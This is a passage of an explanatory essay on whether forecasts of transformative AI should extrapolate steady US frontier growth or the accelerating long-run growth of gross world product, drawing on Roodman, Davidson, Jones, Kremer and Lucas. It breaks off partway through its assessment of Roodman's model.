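# Steady frontier growth or accelerating world growth: which record to extrapolate when dating transformative AI

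## Two records of economic growth and the forecasts they give

Economic growth is the increase in an economy's output over time. Economists measure output by gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation so that different years are comparable. Gross world product (GWP) is the sum of GDP across all countries. Dividing either one by population gives income per person, the usual measure of living standards.

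Two long records of economic growth give very different forecasts. GDP per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year since 1870. The growth rate of gross world product (GWP), estimated back to 10,000 BCE, has risen from less than 0.03% a year to around 3%. If the American trend continues to 2100, GDP per person will be a little over four times today's level, in an economy that behaves much as it does now. If world growth keeps accelerating as it has, it will pass 30% a year within decades. This difference matters for forecasting AI because "transformative AI" is often defined by a rate of economic growth.

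### A straight line and a curve

Both records are easiest to read on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from $1,000 to $2,000 is as tall as the step from $10,000 to $20,000. Exponential growth, which has a constant percentage rate and therefore a constant doubling time, appears as a straight line on this scale. A higher rate gives a steeper line.

*The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2016) plots American GDP per person, which rose from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. It stayed close to a trend line of 2% growth a year throughout. The only large departure was the Great Depression, and GDP per person had returned to the line by about 1939. Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, follows the custom of using the United States to represent the frontier economy, meaning the country or group of countries with the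 highest technology and income per person at a given time. The American record since 1870 is therefore the usual frontier series.

Gross world product (GWP) has grown super-exponentially, meaning that its percentage growth rate has itself risen over time. The series in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, which is four million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400 a year, and ends at about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. Even on a logarithmic scale, it is nearly flat for millennia and then turns upward. In the data used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021), GWP growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 CE and 3% shortly after 1900. The first of those tenfold rises took some 6,400 years and the second about 500, and a third would bring growth to 30% a year.

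The stakes are easier to see in doubling times than in percentages this small. At a constant annual growth rate *g*, the doubling time is ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after 25 years, starting from 1 | Where the rate appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 231 years | 1.08 | GWP around 1400 |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.64 | US GDP per person since 1870 |
| 3% | 23 years | 2.09 | GWP shortly after 1900 and, roughly, today |
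| 30% | 2.6 years | 706 | No precedent for the world as a whole |

Davidson calls growth in gross world product (GWP) above 30% a year "explosive growth", a threshold about ten times the modern rate. At 30% a year, world output would multiply more than a hundredfold by a child's eighteenth birthday. At 2%, incomes double twice over a seventy-year life, and at 0.3%, growth is too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

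The third tenfold rise in growth, to 30%, would have arrived by about 1950 if it had followed the same shortening schedule as the first two. It did not, so the world series has already fallen behind its earlier pattern, and anyone who extrapolates it has to treat the last few decades as a lag or a pause.

### How the two records fit together

It is tempting to treat the two series as rival measurements of one thing. They are better understood as a whole and one of its parts. World output is the number of people multiplied by average income, and average world income is frontier income multiplied by whatever fraction of it the average person receives:

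GWP = population × frontier income per person × (average world income ÷ frontier income)

When quantities multiply, their growth rates add. (The sum is exact for continuously compounded rates and very nearly exact for annual rates of a few percent.) So:

**growth of GWP = population growth + frontier growth per person + growth of the ratio of average world income to frontier income**

The last term is mostly catch-up growth, which poorer countries get by adopting methods already in use at the frontier. The standard example is Japan's fast growth in the decades after the Second World War.

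The conventional forecast follows from the identity. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) sets out this forecast before challenging it. American income per person has grown by 1.7% a year since 1820. Population growth, now about 1% a year, falls to 0.7% by 2100 even in the United Nations' high projection. Catch-up growth fades as countries approach the frontier. Without it, the other two rates sum to 2.4%, and Roodman puts long-run GWP growth on this view at 2.5% a year or less.

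Catch-up has to fade because average world income cannot rise above frontier income. Suppose the average is now a quarter of the frontier level and the whole gap closes over 75 years. That would add a little under two percentage points to annual GWP growth. With frontier growth of 2% and population growth of 0.7%, the total would still be less than 5%. Catch-up can make the world economy grow faster than the frontier for a long time, as it has recently, but it cannot produce explosive growth.

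The population term cannot produce explosive growth either, at least while it counts human beings, who do not multiply at 20 or 30% a year. An AI system that does a person's work adds to output without adding to the population, so its contribution appears in the identity as higher income per person. Explosive growth in this century would therefore have to appear as a break in the frontier series. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the long world record, because for most of that record the acceleration came through population. Until about 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, and GWP grew mostly because the number of people grew. The estimates of world income per person that Roodman takes from the economic historian Angus Maddison are $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500, a gain of about a fifth in fifteen centuries.

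### Three choices in one

"The frontier since 1870" and "the world since 10,000 BCE" differ in three ways. The first record covers output per person at the frontier over 150 years, while the second covers total output for the whole world over 12,000 years. A forecaster could make each of these choices separately, for example by studying total output at the frontier, or income per person across the world, over a long or short period.

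Considering them separately is the best way to see which one creates the conflict. Roodman fitted one statistical model to four series that all begin in 10,000 BCE: GWP, world population, world income per person, and income per person in France, which stands in for the frontier because its records go back so far. The fitted growth was super-exponential in all four. The fits for the two income series were worse, and the two earliest French figures are actually world averages, so the French result is weaker evidence than it appears. Still, it agrees with Jones's figures for Western Europe and the United States, where income per person roughly doubled between the year 1 and 1820 and then rose more than twentyfold in the next two centuries. Jones calls the steadiness of modern frontier growth "most certainly misleading" as a guide to earlier history.

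Davidson made the reverse comparison by shortening the records. Roodman's model has a parameter for how strongly growth rises with the size of the economy, and a value of zero means plain exponential growth. The estimate is 0.55 for GWP since 10,000 BCE and 0.03 for GWP since 1800. In the Open Philanthropy edition of his report, Davidson warns that the model fits the post-1800 series poorly. He adds that models of this type, applied to GWP since 1950 alone, typically imply that growth is slowing toward a plateau.

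| Measure | Place | Record begins | Shape of growth | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per person | United States | 1870 | Close to exponential | Jones |
| Per person | United States | 1650 | Super-exponential | Davidson |
| Per person | France | 10,000 BCE | Super-exponential | Roodman |
| Total | England | 1800 | Close to exponential | Davidson |
| Total | England | 1300 | Super-exponential | Davidson |
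| Total | World | 1950 | Slowing | Open Philanthropy |
| Total | World | 1800 | Barely super-exponential | Davidson |
| Total | World | 10,000 BCE | Super-exponential | Roodman |

Whether a record shows accelerating growth depends much more on its starting date than on whether it tracks totals or averages, or one country or the whole world. Records that reach back well before 1800 show acceleration whichever of these they track, while records confined to the last century and a half mostly do not. The boundary is blurred, since growth in American income per person still speeds up during the nineteenth century if the series starts in 1800. But the dispute is mainly about how much history to count, and only secondarily about whether to use the frontier or the world.

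The other choices still affect a forecast. Roodman and Davidson both reason that GWP is the natural series to extrapolate if the goal is to predict GWP. Roodman adds that total output is a better sign than population of a society's capacity to innovate, and Davidson acknowledges that GWP supports explosive growth more strongly than the other available series do. That is a fair reason to examine GWP closely, but it also means that the headline comparison is between the steadiest record and the one most favorable to acceleration. Forecasters who start from the frontier do so because only frontier growth can permanently raise world income per person.

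### Three forecasts, and why AI forecasters want one

These records have led to three positions. Those who extrapolate the frontier series expect income per person in the richest countries to keep growing at about 2% a year, with GWP growing slightly faster. Those who extrapolate the world series expect the growth rate to start rising again and pass 30% a year before 2100. A third view, based mostly on the economist Robin Hanson's work from 2000, holds that long periods of steady growth are separated by abrupt increases in the growth rate, so forecasters should estimate when the next increase will come and how large it will be.

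None of these positions is as rigid as a one-sentence summary suggests. Davidson's "standard story", which corresponds to the frontier position, allows for growth to slow sharply by 2100 or to rise to 4%, but not to increase tenfold.

All three are attempts at an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar past cases rather than the details of the case at hand. Roodman borrows the idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that predictions are more accurate when an outside view is added to an inside view, which is based on those details. Roodman treats the 2.5% forecast as the inside view and the forecast from the 12,000-year record as the outside view. These labels are debatable, because although the 2.5% forecast uses details such as population projections, its largest component comes from extending a long trend, which is ordinarily considered an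 outside view. The two camps disagree about which part of the past is similar to the coming century, and using an outside view doesn't resolve that disagreement.

Records of wheat harvests and medieval wages are relevant to forecasting transformative AI because some forecasters define it by its effect on economic growth. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Davidson's at Open Philanthropy, used the term to mean AI that drives GWP growth to about 20 to 30% a year. Cotra's draft report put the probability of such AI at roughly 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. Davidson thought these probabilities were high for an extraordinary claim and saw growth economics as an independent check. Strong grounds to expect GWP growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would also be strong grounds to expect no transformative AI in Cotra's sense this century, however capable AI becomes.

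Cotra's definition of transformative AI is narrower than the everyday sense of "transformative". *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a summary of recent work by Jones, quotes the judgment that AI will likely be "the most transformative technology of the modern era", alongside an expectation of only modest effects on growth in the medium term. These two claims are compatible. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) argues that growth speeds up only after automation has removed the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that hold back everything connected to them. AI could therefore change medicine, war and office work and still fall short of Cotra's threshold. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) uses the word even more loosely. In the mildest of its three scenarios for 2026 to 2030,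 AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by the end of the period.

A well-founded forecast of steady growth would also count against transformative AI more directly than a forecast of explosive growth would count in its favor, because a curve fitted to past GWP doesn't show what will cause the next rise. Roodman names AI as the most plausible cause, but the case for that rests on what machines can already do and might come to do, which is not in any growth series.

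## The case for extrapolating from the frontier economy

Economists who forecast from the frontier series accept that world growth accelerated, but they attribute the acceleration partly to population growth and catch-up. Population growth is slowing toward zero and catch-up must eventually end, which leaves frontier growth as the only lasting component of GWP growth. On this view, extending the GWP curve wrongly assumes that the other two will continue indefinitely.

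If that is right, most of the acceleration in GWP since 1870 should turn out to be population growth and catch-up.

### The sources of world growth since 1870

Roodman tabulates both world population and world income per person, so GWP growth can be split into growth in each. Between 1870 and 1913, GWP rose from $1,128 billion to $2,767 billion in 1990 dollars. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 0.897, and dividing by 43 years gives growth of 2.1% a year. Population rose from 1.28 billion to 1.79 billion, or 0.8% a year, and income per person rose from $884 to $1,543, or 1.3% a year. Apart from rounding, these two rates sum to the GWP growth rate.

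The second step is to subtract American growth per person from world growth per person, which leaves catch-up. The American figures in the table are Angus Maddison's up to 1973. Those from then to 2018 come from the 2020 release of the Maddison Project, a group of economic historians who continue his work.

| Period | GWP | Population | World income per person | US income per person | Catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
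| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −0.8 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.8 | 1.9 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| 1973–2019 | 3.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| *of which* 1973–1995 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| *of which* 1995–2018 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.9 |

*Growth in percent per year.*

World growth peaked in the period that ended in 1973, at more than twice its rate before the First World War. Faster population growth accounted for 1.1 percentage points of the 2.7-point increase, other countries' shift from falling behind the United States to catching up for 1.0, and faster American growth for 0.6. As the frontier view predicts, about three quarters of the acceleration came from the first two components, which cannot last.

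The slowdown after 1973 fits the argument less well. Slower American growth accounts for 0.8 points of the 1.5-point fall in world growth, more than the 0.5 from slower population growth. So frontier growth has not been perfectly steady, and there are other reasons to doubt that the 2% rate is as constant as it looks.

Catch-up on a world scale is mostly a development of the last few decades, hence the negative numbers in the last column. The average person in the world had about 36% of the average American's income in 1870, 22% in 1950, 24% in 1973, 22% in 1995 and 27% in 2018. At the pace of 1995 to 2018, closing the rest of the gap would take about 140 years. Economists in the frontier camp are right that catch-up must end, but these figures don't suggest that it must end soon.

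Some of the negative numbers are less certain than others. Broadberry and Fukao, in *The Cambridge Economic History of the Modern World*, put British income per person ahead of American income in 1870 and behind it by 1913, so part of America's rapid growth in the first period was catch-up with Britain. Measuring frontier growth from British income in 1870 to American income in 1913 gives 1.2% a year and changes world catch-up from −0.5 to about +0.1. The Maddison Project also puts American income in 1913 higher than Maddison did, which lowers American growth from 1913 to 1950 to about 1.1% a year and the shortfall to 0.3 points. The world average fell behind between 1913 and 1950 on either set of figures, but the size of the shortfall is uncertain.

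World income per person is an average over people, so it also falls relative to the frontier when population grows fastest in poor countries, even if income per person in every country grows as fast as at the frontier. A negative number in the last column therefore does not have to mean that poor countries were growing more slowly than rich ones.

The last two rows are the most useful for the frontier argument. Between them, GWP growth rose from 3.0% to 3.6% a year, while American growth and population growth both slowed. The acceleration came entirely from catch-up growth, but a forecaster who looked only at GWP might have extrapolated it.

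### Acceleration behind a steady leader

Lucas (2000), in *Some Macroeconomics for the 21st Century*, gave the best-known argument that the same process could account for the much longer acceleration since the Industrial Revolution. Lucas simulated a simple model of how technology spreads between countries, adapted from earlier work by the economist Robert Tamura. Every country starts out poor and stagnant. One, the leader, begins to grow at a constant 2% a year. The others begin later, at random dates. A late starter grows faster than the leader because it can adopt what the leader has already worked out, and the further behind it is, the faster it grows. As it closes the gap, its growth slows toward 2%.

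A small example with invented numbers shows what this does to the world total. Take ten countries with equal and constant populations, all with the same income in 1800. One starts to grow in 1800, one in 1850, two in 1900, four in 1950 and two in 2000. A country that has started grows each year at

2% + 2.5% × ln(leader's income ÷ its own income)

A country that starts growing in 1950 does so when the leader is twenty times as rich. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the country's growth starts at 9.5% a year and then slows.

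| Period | Countries growing | Leader's growth | Growth of world income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800–1850 | 1 | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| 1850–1900 | 2 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 1900–1950 | 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 1950–2000 | 8 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 2000–2050 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 2050–2100 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 2100–2150 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

*Growth in percent per year.*

World growth rises nearly tenfold over two centuries and then falls back toward 2%. It rises both because more countries are growing and because those countries make up an increasing share of the total. A super-exponential curve fitted to the first four rows would imply an explosion in the twenty-first century. That prediction would be wrong, because the leader's growth never changed and no country's population grew. Adding a rise and fall in population growth would make the peak in world growth higher.

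Lucas's paper forecast in 2000 that countries would converge, even though the most recent decades of data showed the world average slipping relative to the United States. Countries have since converged at nearly a percentage point a year. It counts in the paper's favor that it made this prediction in advance, though a single episode dominated by a few large Asian economies is not much of a test.

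Convergence has also been patchier than Lucas's model implies. Liu and McKibbin (2025), in *Long-Term Projections of the World Economy*, report that since 1960 income per person has risen nearly tenfold in upper-middle-income countries and fourfold in high-income ones, but has hardly changed in low-income countries. They cite a review of convergence research that concluded that poor countries do not catch up automatically, and that growth in many of them starts and stops. They attribute the failures largely to institutional problems, such as weak property rights and unreliable courts. If some countries never start catching up, world growth will be lower than the model predicts, so patchy convergence does not support a forecast of explosive growth.

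A more serious limitation is that Lucas begins with stagnation in 1800 and assumes that the leader grows at 2%. The model therefore doesn't explain why a leader appeared at all, or why GWP growth had already risen at least tenfold between 5000 BCE and 1800. It does show that world growth can accelerate for two centuries without any acceleration at the frontier. This is a challenge to arguments for explosive growth that rest on the period since 1800, but not to those that rest on the previous ten thousand years.

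### The case for projecting 2%

Once population growth and catch-up stop adding to world growth, the forecast depends entirely on the growth rate of the frontier economy, the United States. The reasons for expecting that rate to stay at 2% are mostly inductive. Electricity, the car, antibiotics, the computer and the internet all spread without durably raising American growth above its trend, though contemporaries had good reason to call each of them revolutionary.

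Jones has suggested, and Liu and McKibbin repeat, that growth may have been stable because a new general-purpose technology (one useful across most of the economy) arrived every few decades. As each one ran into diminishing returns, the next took over. If so, steady growth already includes a series of technological revolutions, and AI may keep the frontier growing at 2% for another generation when growth might otherwise have fallen. Liu and McKibbin similarly suggest that AI could offset a slowdown in productivity growth in the rich countries.

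The most persuasive part of the frontier case is its explanation of how a technology can be enormously important without changing the growth rate. The explanation depends on AI being similar to electricity and the computer. Those technologies made researchers more productive but never replaced them, so a technology that could do the research itself might not follow the same pattern.

The frontier record also has better data behind it. Bolt and van Zanden, economic historians who work on the Maddison Project, grade the quality of GDP estimates by region and date on a four-point scale. The group of countries that includes the United States gets the third-highest grade for 1870, the second-highest for 1920 and the highest from 1950 on. Sub-Saharan Africa gets the lowest grade until 1920, and Bolt and van Zanden call most of its figures before 1950 highly speculative. A world total has to include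 these weaker estimates. But no official statistics fully cover GDP anywhere before 1900, according to the Maddison Project's documentation (reproduced in Our World in Data's *GDP per capita*), so the first thirty years of the American series are also a reconstruction.

Before considering any theory, Davidson would rely on the frontier trend for predictions about the near future, because its data are more recent and more reliable, and would give more weight to the long world series as the horizon lengthens. This rule seems sensible, but it doesn't settle the forecast for 2100, which is too far off to count as the near future even though the time until then is much shorter than the period the frontier record covers.

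### The standard projections

Governments, banks and international organizations routinely publish growth projections that run for decades, and they build most of them on the frontier. Liu and McKibbin collected 22 such studies of the global economy, all from about the last decade. Thirteen use the same basic method, which starts from a production function:

Y = A × K^α × (H × L)^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, L is labor, and H is human capital, usually estimated from years of schooling. A is total factor productivity, or how efficiently an economy combines its inputs, and economists treat it as a measure of technology. The exponent α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%.

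The forecaster then projects each input. Labor comes from the United Nations' population projections, sometimes adjusted for how many people work. Schooling follows its past trend toward the level of the leading countries. Investment usually moves toward a long-run share of output. Technology grows at an assumed rate at the frontier, nearly always the United States, and faster elsewhere in proportion to each country's distance from it.

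Technology is the only one of these inputs that can sustain growth in output per worker. With α at one third, a common value, each doubling of the capital stock raises output by only 26% but doubles the cost of maintaining it. Schooling cannot rise indefinitely either. In the long run, output per worker grows at the growth rate of total factor productivity divided by (1 − α), regardless of how much the country saves.

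The projections therefore depend mostly on the assumed frontier rate, and the studies disagree about it. The Australian Treasury assumed that American labor productivity would grow 1.7% a year. The accounting firm PwC assumed 1.5% for American total factor productivity, which implies faster growth in labor productivity because capital grows along with technology. In the OECD's long-term model, every country converges on labor efficiency growth of 1% a year, with about 2.4% of the remaining gap closing each year. Extending each assumption for 75 years, past the end of the projections, shows how much they differ.

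| Projection | Assumption about technology | Long-run growth in output per worker | Output per worker after 75 years, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Labor efficiency grows 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.1 |
| Australian Treasury | Labor productivity grows 1.7% | 1.7% | 3.5 |
| PwC | Total factor productivity grows 1.5% | 2.25%, if α is one third | 5.3 |

Workers at the end of the century could be twice or five times as productive as today's, depending on the growth rate each forecaster assumed. That range is wide by the standards of economic policy, but the assumed rates are much closer to each other than any of them is to 30% a year.

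Population growth, the other half of the projection, is expected to fall. In its 2024 outlook, the United Nations projected that the world's population would rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and be slightly lower in 2100, which is average growth of about 0.3% a year. Roodman's ceiling of 2.5% for long-run GWP growth used the UN's high projection instead. With population flat and catch-up complete, GWP would grow only as fast as frontier income, at 2% or less. World growth between 1995 and 2018 was 3.6%, so the frontier view implies that the growth rate will fall by almost half.

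Liu and McKibbin find that the studies they survey generally agree that growth in world income per person will keep slowing, because populations are aging, technology is advancing more slowly, investment is weaker and schooling is no longer rising as it once did. The projections are similar for rich countries but differ widely for poor ones, where assumptions about catch-up matter most.

The 22 studies share assumptions, so their agreement shouldn't count as 22 separate pieces of evidence against explosive growth. All of them assume that technology converges across countries, and most take the frontier's growth rate as given. They also deliberately leave out major technological breakthroughs. Liu and McKibbin explain that such breakthroughs will probably occur but are too uncertain in nature to put into a baseline, and that a conservative baseline is more useful for comparing policies. This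 approach makes sense for a finance ministry that wants to know whether it can afford its pensions, but a projection that excludes breakthroughs by design can't be used to estimate how likely one is. In addition, only five of the 22 studies run to 2100.

Davidson found much the same in a separate search of papers that extrapolate GWP to 2100. Most of them treated technology as exogenous, meaning that the modeler sets its growth, usually at a constant rate, and the model does not explain it. Such a model extends the past trend but gives no independent reason to expect that trend to continue.

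### What economists expect

Surveys partly avoid this problem, since an economist answering a questionnaire can allow for possibilities that a baseline leaves out. In a survey published in 2018, Peter Christensen, Kenneth Gillingham and William Nordhaus asked experts about economic growth through 2100. The mean forecast for growth in world income per person was 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

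Davidson reports that a normal distribution fits the answers well. With those numbers, such a distribution puts 90% of the probability between 0.3% and 3.9% growth a year. Over eighty years, the lower rate would make the average person about a quarter richer, and the upper rate would multiply income by 21. The experts were therefore quite uncertain, but their range included stagnation and rapid growth, not explosive growth. Every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year. Extending the fitted curves would put the probability of explosive growth far below 1%.

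The answers don't fully support that last step. The survey had no questions about explosive growth or about any outcome that a respondent considered less than 10% likely. Davidson notes that the answers are strictly compatible with a 9% probability of explosive growth, though he doubts that many respondents had anything like that in mind. An average also doesn't show how growth changes over the period. Suppose income grows at 2% a year for 71 years and then at 30% for nine. Growth over the 80 years averages 4.8%, so an expert could expect explosive growth in the 2090s and still answer that growth would average less than 5%.

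The respondents were not specialists in the question, either. They rated their own expertise at about 6 on a scale where 5 meant having studied the subject without specializing in it and 10 meant being a leading expert. Few economists work on growth over such long horizons, so it is hard to say who the specialists would be.

Davidson's most important caveat is that the questionnaire gave the experts growth rates for 1900 to 2000 and a warm-up question about recent growth in American GDP per person. It did not show them the longer record of accelerating growth, or mention advanced AI or any other mechanism that might restart the acceleration. An expert who took the prompt seriously would start from about 2% and adjust. The survey is therefore reasonable evidence of what economists expect when they think about the twentieth century, but much weaker evidence that they considered the longer record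 and rejected it. Giving half the respondents the series back to 10,000 BCE would have shown how much of the consensus came from the prompt.

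## The case for extrapolating from world output

Forecasters who expect growth to accelerate again start from the record that the 2018 survey left out, the long rise in the growth rate of GWP. They argue that ideas spread between countries, so growth comes from the world economy as a whole rather than from the United States. They also argue that an outside view should use the longest record available, and the years since 1870 are only about 1% of the time since 10,000 BCE.

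### How much 150 years should count

One can argue from the longer record without a theory of growth. Davidson reasons that if nobody knows why growth sped up in the past, nobody can rule out that it will speed up again, and that 120 steady years are too few to change that. Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. By his estimates, GWP was no higher in 500 CE than in 200, and slightly lower in 1400 than in 1200. A forecaster in 1400 who extrapolated from the previous two centuries would have predicted permanent stagnation.

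The record can also be measured in doublings of output. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled about fifteen and a half times between 10,000 BCE and 2019, and six of those doublings, nearly 40% of the total, came after 1870. Doublings are arguably a better measure than years for those who extrapolate the world series, because they believe that growth depends on the size of the economy.

Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE, although estimates of world output go back to 1 million BCE and he fitted his model to those as well. He prefers the later start because the older figures are especially conjectural, and because language, which evolved 40,000 to 50,000 years ago, changed how ideas spread. These are good reasons, but he is judging which part of the past resembles the future, as are economists who start in 1870.

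### Why growth might depend on the size of the world economy

The theoretical case begins with the fact that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one person's use doesn't get in the way of another's. Most goods are rival. Two farmers, for example, can't plow different fields with the same plow at the same time. But any number of factories can follow the same instructions for a chemical process at once, an example given by Romer (1990). A discovery therefore takes the same research effort whether a thousand people will use it or a billion.

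*Growth and Ideas* (Jones 2004) explains that the non-rivalry of ideas is likely to give an economy increasing returns to scale, which means that doubling all the inputs more than doubles output. A company that wants to double its production of computers can build an identical factory, with the same number of workers and machines, without having to invent the computer again. Doubling the rival inputs is therefore enough to double output, so if the stock of ideas also doubles, output must more than double.

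Roodman uses a small example to show how this leads to acceleration. An economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. Reinvestment is now four times as large, so the next generation adds four units to each input, which raises each from 2 to 6 and output to 36. One more round raises output to 1,764. Output has multiplied by 4, then 9, then 49. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have doubled every generation, which is ordinary exponential growth.

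The example depends on every input being accumulable, meaning it grows when output grows. Capital and skills clearly do. Labor did too as long as more food led to more people, which was true for most of history but is no longer true in rich countries.

### Population and technology before 1500

The best-known test of this theory is Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*. Kremer assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something, regardless of how many other people there are. The growth rate of technology is then proportional to population:

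growth of technology = *g* × population

Here *g* is research productivity per person. Kremer also followed Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows until income falls back to a fixed level, so that better technology leads to more people and not to richer ones. If land's share of output is one third, a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. Combining the two assumptions gives:

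growth of population = (*g* ÷ land's share) × population

In this equation, a population's growth rate rises as the population gets larger. If technology advanced at a constant rate instead, population would grow exponentially, at a rate that didn't depend on its size.

Kremer compared the equation with estimates of world population from 1 million BCE to 1990. Annual population growth was about half a percentage point higher for each additional billion people, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through the origin, as the theory predicts. The acceleration began long before the Industrial Revolution. Population grew by less than 0.001% a year before 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from then until 1 CE, and 0.073% from 1 CE to 1600.

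The relationship has since broken down. At half a percentage point per billion people, the 2019 population of 7.6 billion should have grown about 4% a year, but it grew about 1%. Kremer had anticipated such a break. A more general version of the model lets population adjust to income gradually, so that income slowly rises and birth rates eventually fall.

An earlier extrapolation had no such provision. In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to 2,000 years of population estimates and predicted, apparently in jest, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. According to Roodman, population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

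A correlation between two rising quantities is weak evidence, so Kremer looked for societies without contact to compare. Modern countries are unsuitable because they share ideas. Belgium had fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) and was much richer, but Belgians could use technology from all over the world. Because ideas spread across borders, Kremer treats the world as the relevant unit.

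Around 10,000 BCE, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. Kremer assumed that all five regions started with similar technology and similar population density, so that a larger area meant more people. If population drives invention, the larger regions should have had more advanced technology by 1500, when Columbus's voyages had just restored contact.

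The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers. Tasmanians lacked several tools that mainland Australians had, including the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. Discover's *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude* describes Tasmania's isolation as the longest known in human history. The people of Flinders Island died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

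| Region | Land area (million km²) | Estimated people per km², about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | under 0.01 | 0 | none given |

Kremer calculates that if technology were unrelated to initial population, the four inhabited regions would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in this order. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

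Those odds overstate the evidence because they assume that every ordering is equally likely unless population matters. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate and more climates to farm in, and either could put the Old World first and the small islands last even if the number of inventors made no difference. Kremer's model is also only partly successful at predicting population densities. It is about right for Australia and Tasmania, but its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate, and it matches the Old World only if research productivity is set about six times as high as the world population record implies. Kremer suggests that errors in the starting population and differences in land quality explain part of the gap.

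The comparison is better evidence that isolation holds a small society back. Kremer adds that ancient Britain and Japan fell behind the nearby mainland after rising seas cut them off, and later got farming or metalworking from immigrants. This evidence supports treating connected societies as a single unit, but it doesn't show that adding people to a world of billions speeds up invention in the same proportion. Romer (1989) concluded in *Endogenous Technological Change* that a large population is not sufficient for growth. In that model, growth depends on the stock of human capital and rises when an economy joins world markets.

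### Roodman's model

Kremer's equation is about people. Roodman applied the same idea to output, in a paper that he wrote in 2020 and posted to the arXiv preprint server in May 2026. Its data end in 2019. The core of the model is one equation:

growth rate of output = *s* × *Y*^*B*

*Y* is GWP, and *s* reflects how much the world reinvests and how productive that investment is. *B* measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is 0.55, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%.

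Any value of *B* above zero makes output infinite at a finite date. With *B* at 0.55, each doubling takes 68% as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes 13.7, the one after that 9.3, and so on. The doublings never stop, but the times shrink so fast that they add up to only 63 years. In general, the time left is:

years until explosion = 1 ÷ (*B* × current growth rate)

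At a growth rate of 3%, a *B* of 0.55 leaves about 60 years, while a *B* of 0.01 leaves more than 3,000. The size of *B* therefore matters much more to a forecaster than whether it is above zero.

The equation leaves out plagues, wars and lucky inventions, so Roodman added a random shock at every instant, along with a small constant rate of depreciation. The resulting model gives a range of possible histories instead of a single curve. In some simulations growth takes off thousands of years early, and in others it has not taken off by the year 5000. Roodman hoped the shocks would make an explosion possible but not inevitable.

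He then searched for the values of *s*, *B* and the other parameters that make the actual GWP series most probable, treating each observation as a step from the previous one. He gave the uncertain ancient observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. After 1950 he used one observation per decade, because short-term fluctuations in annual data could hide the long-term trend. With annual data, the estimate of *B* falls to 0.43.

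The preferred estimate of *B* is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the median simulated history explodes in 2047, with a standard error of 8 years. The probability that output never explodes is about 1 in 10^69, so the shocks did not make the explosion avoidable, though Roodman had hoped they would. That figure assumes the model is correct, so it does not measure how likely an explosion is in the real world.

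### How well the estimate holds up

If *s* is zero, the model becomes one of exponential growth with random shocks. Roodman tested this restriction and rejected it (*p* < 0.001), which confirms that GWP has not grown at one constant average rate since 10,000 BCE. This does not count against the frontier camp, which never thought that it had, or against Robin Hanson's theory of abrupt increases, which also predicts that a single exponential will fit badly.

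A more obvious worry is that nobody measured GWP in 5000 BCE. For the period before 1500, Roodman had world income per person for only two dates, the years 1 and 1000, and a subsistence figure for 10,000 BCE. He filled in the rest by assuming that income rose and fell with population. The ancient part of the series is therefore mostly an estimate of population. Its main source is an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who admitted, half-jokingly, that they occasionally made up numbers.

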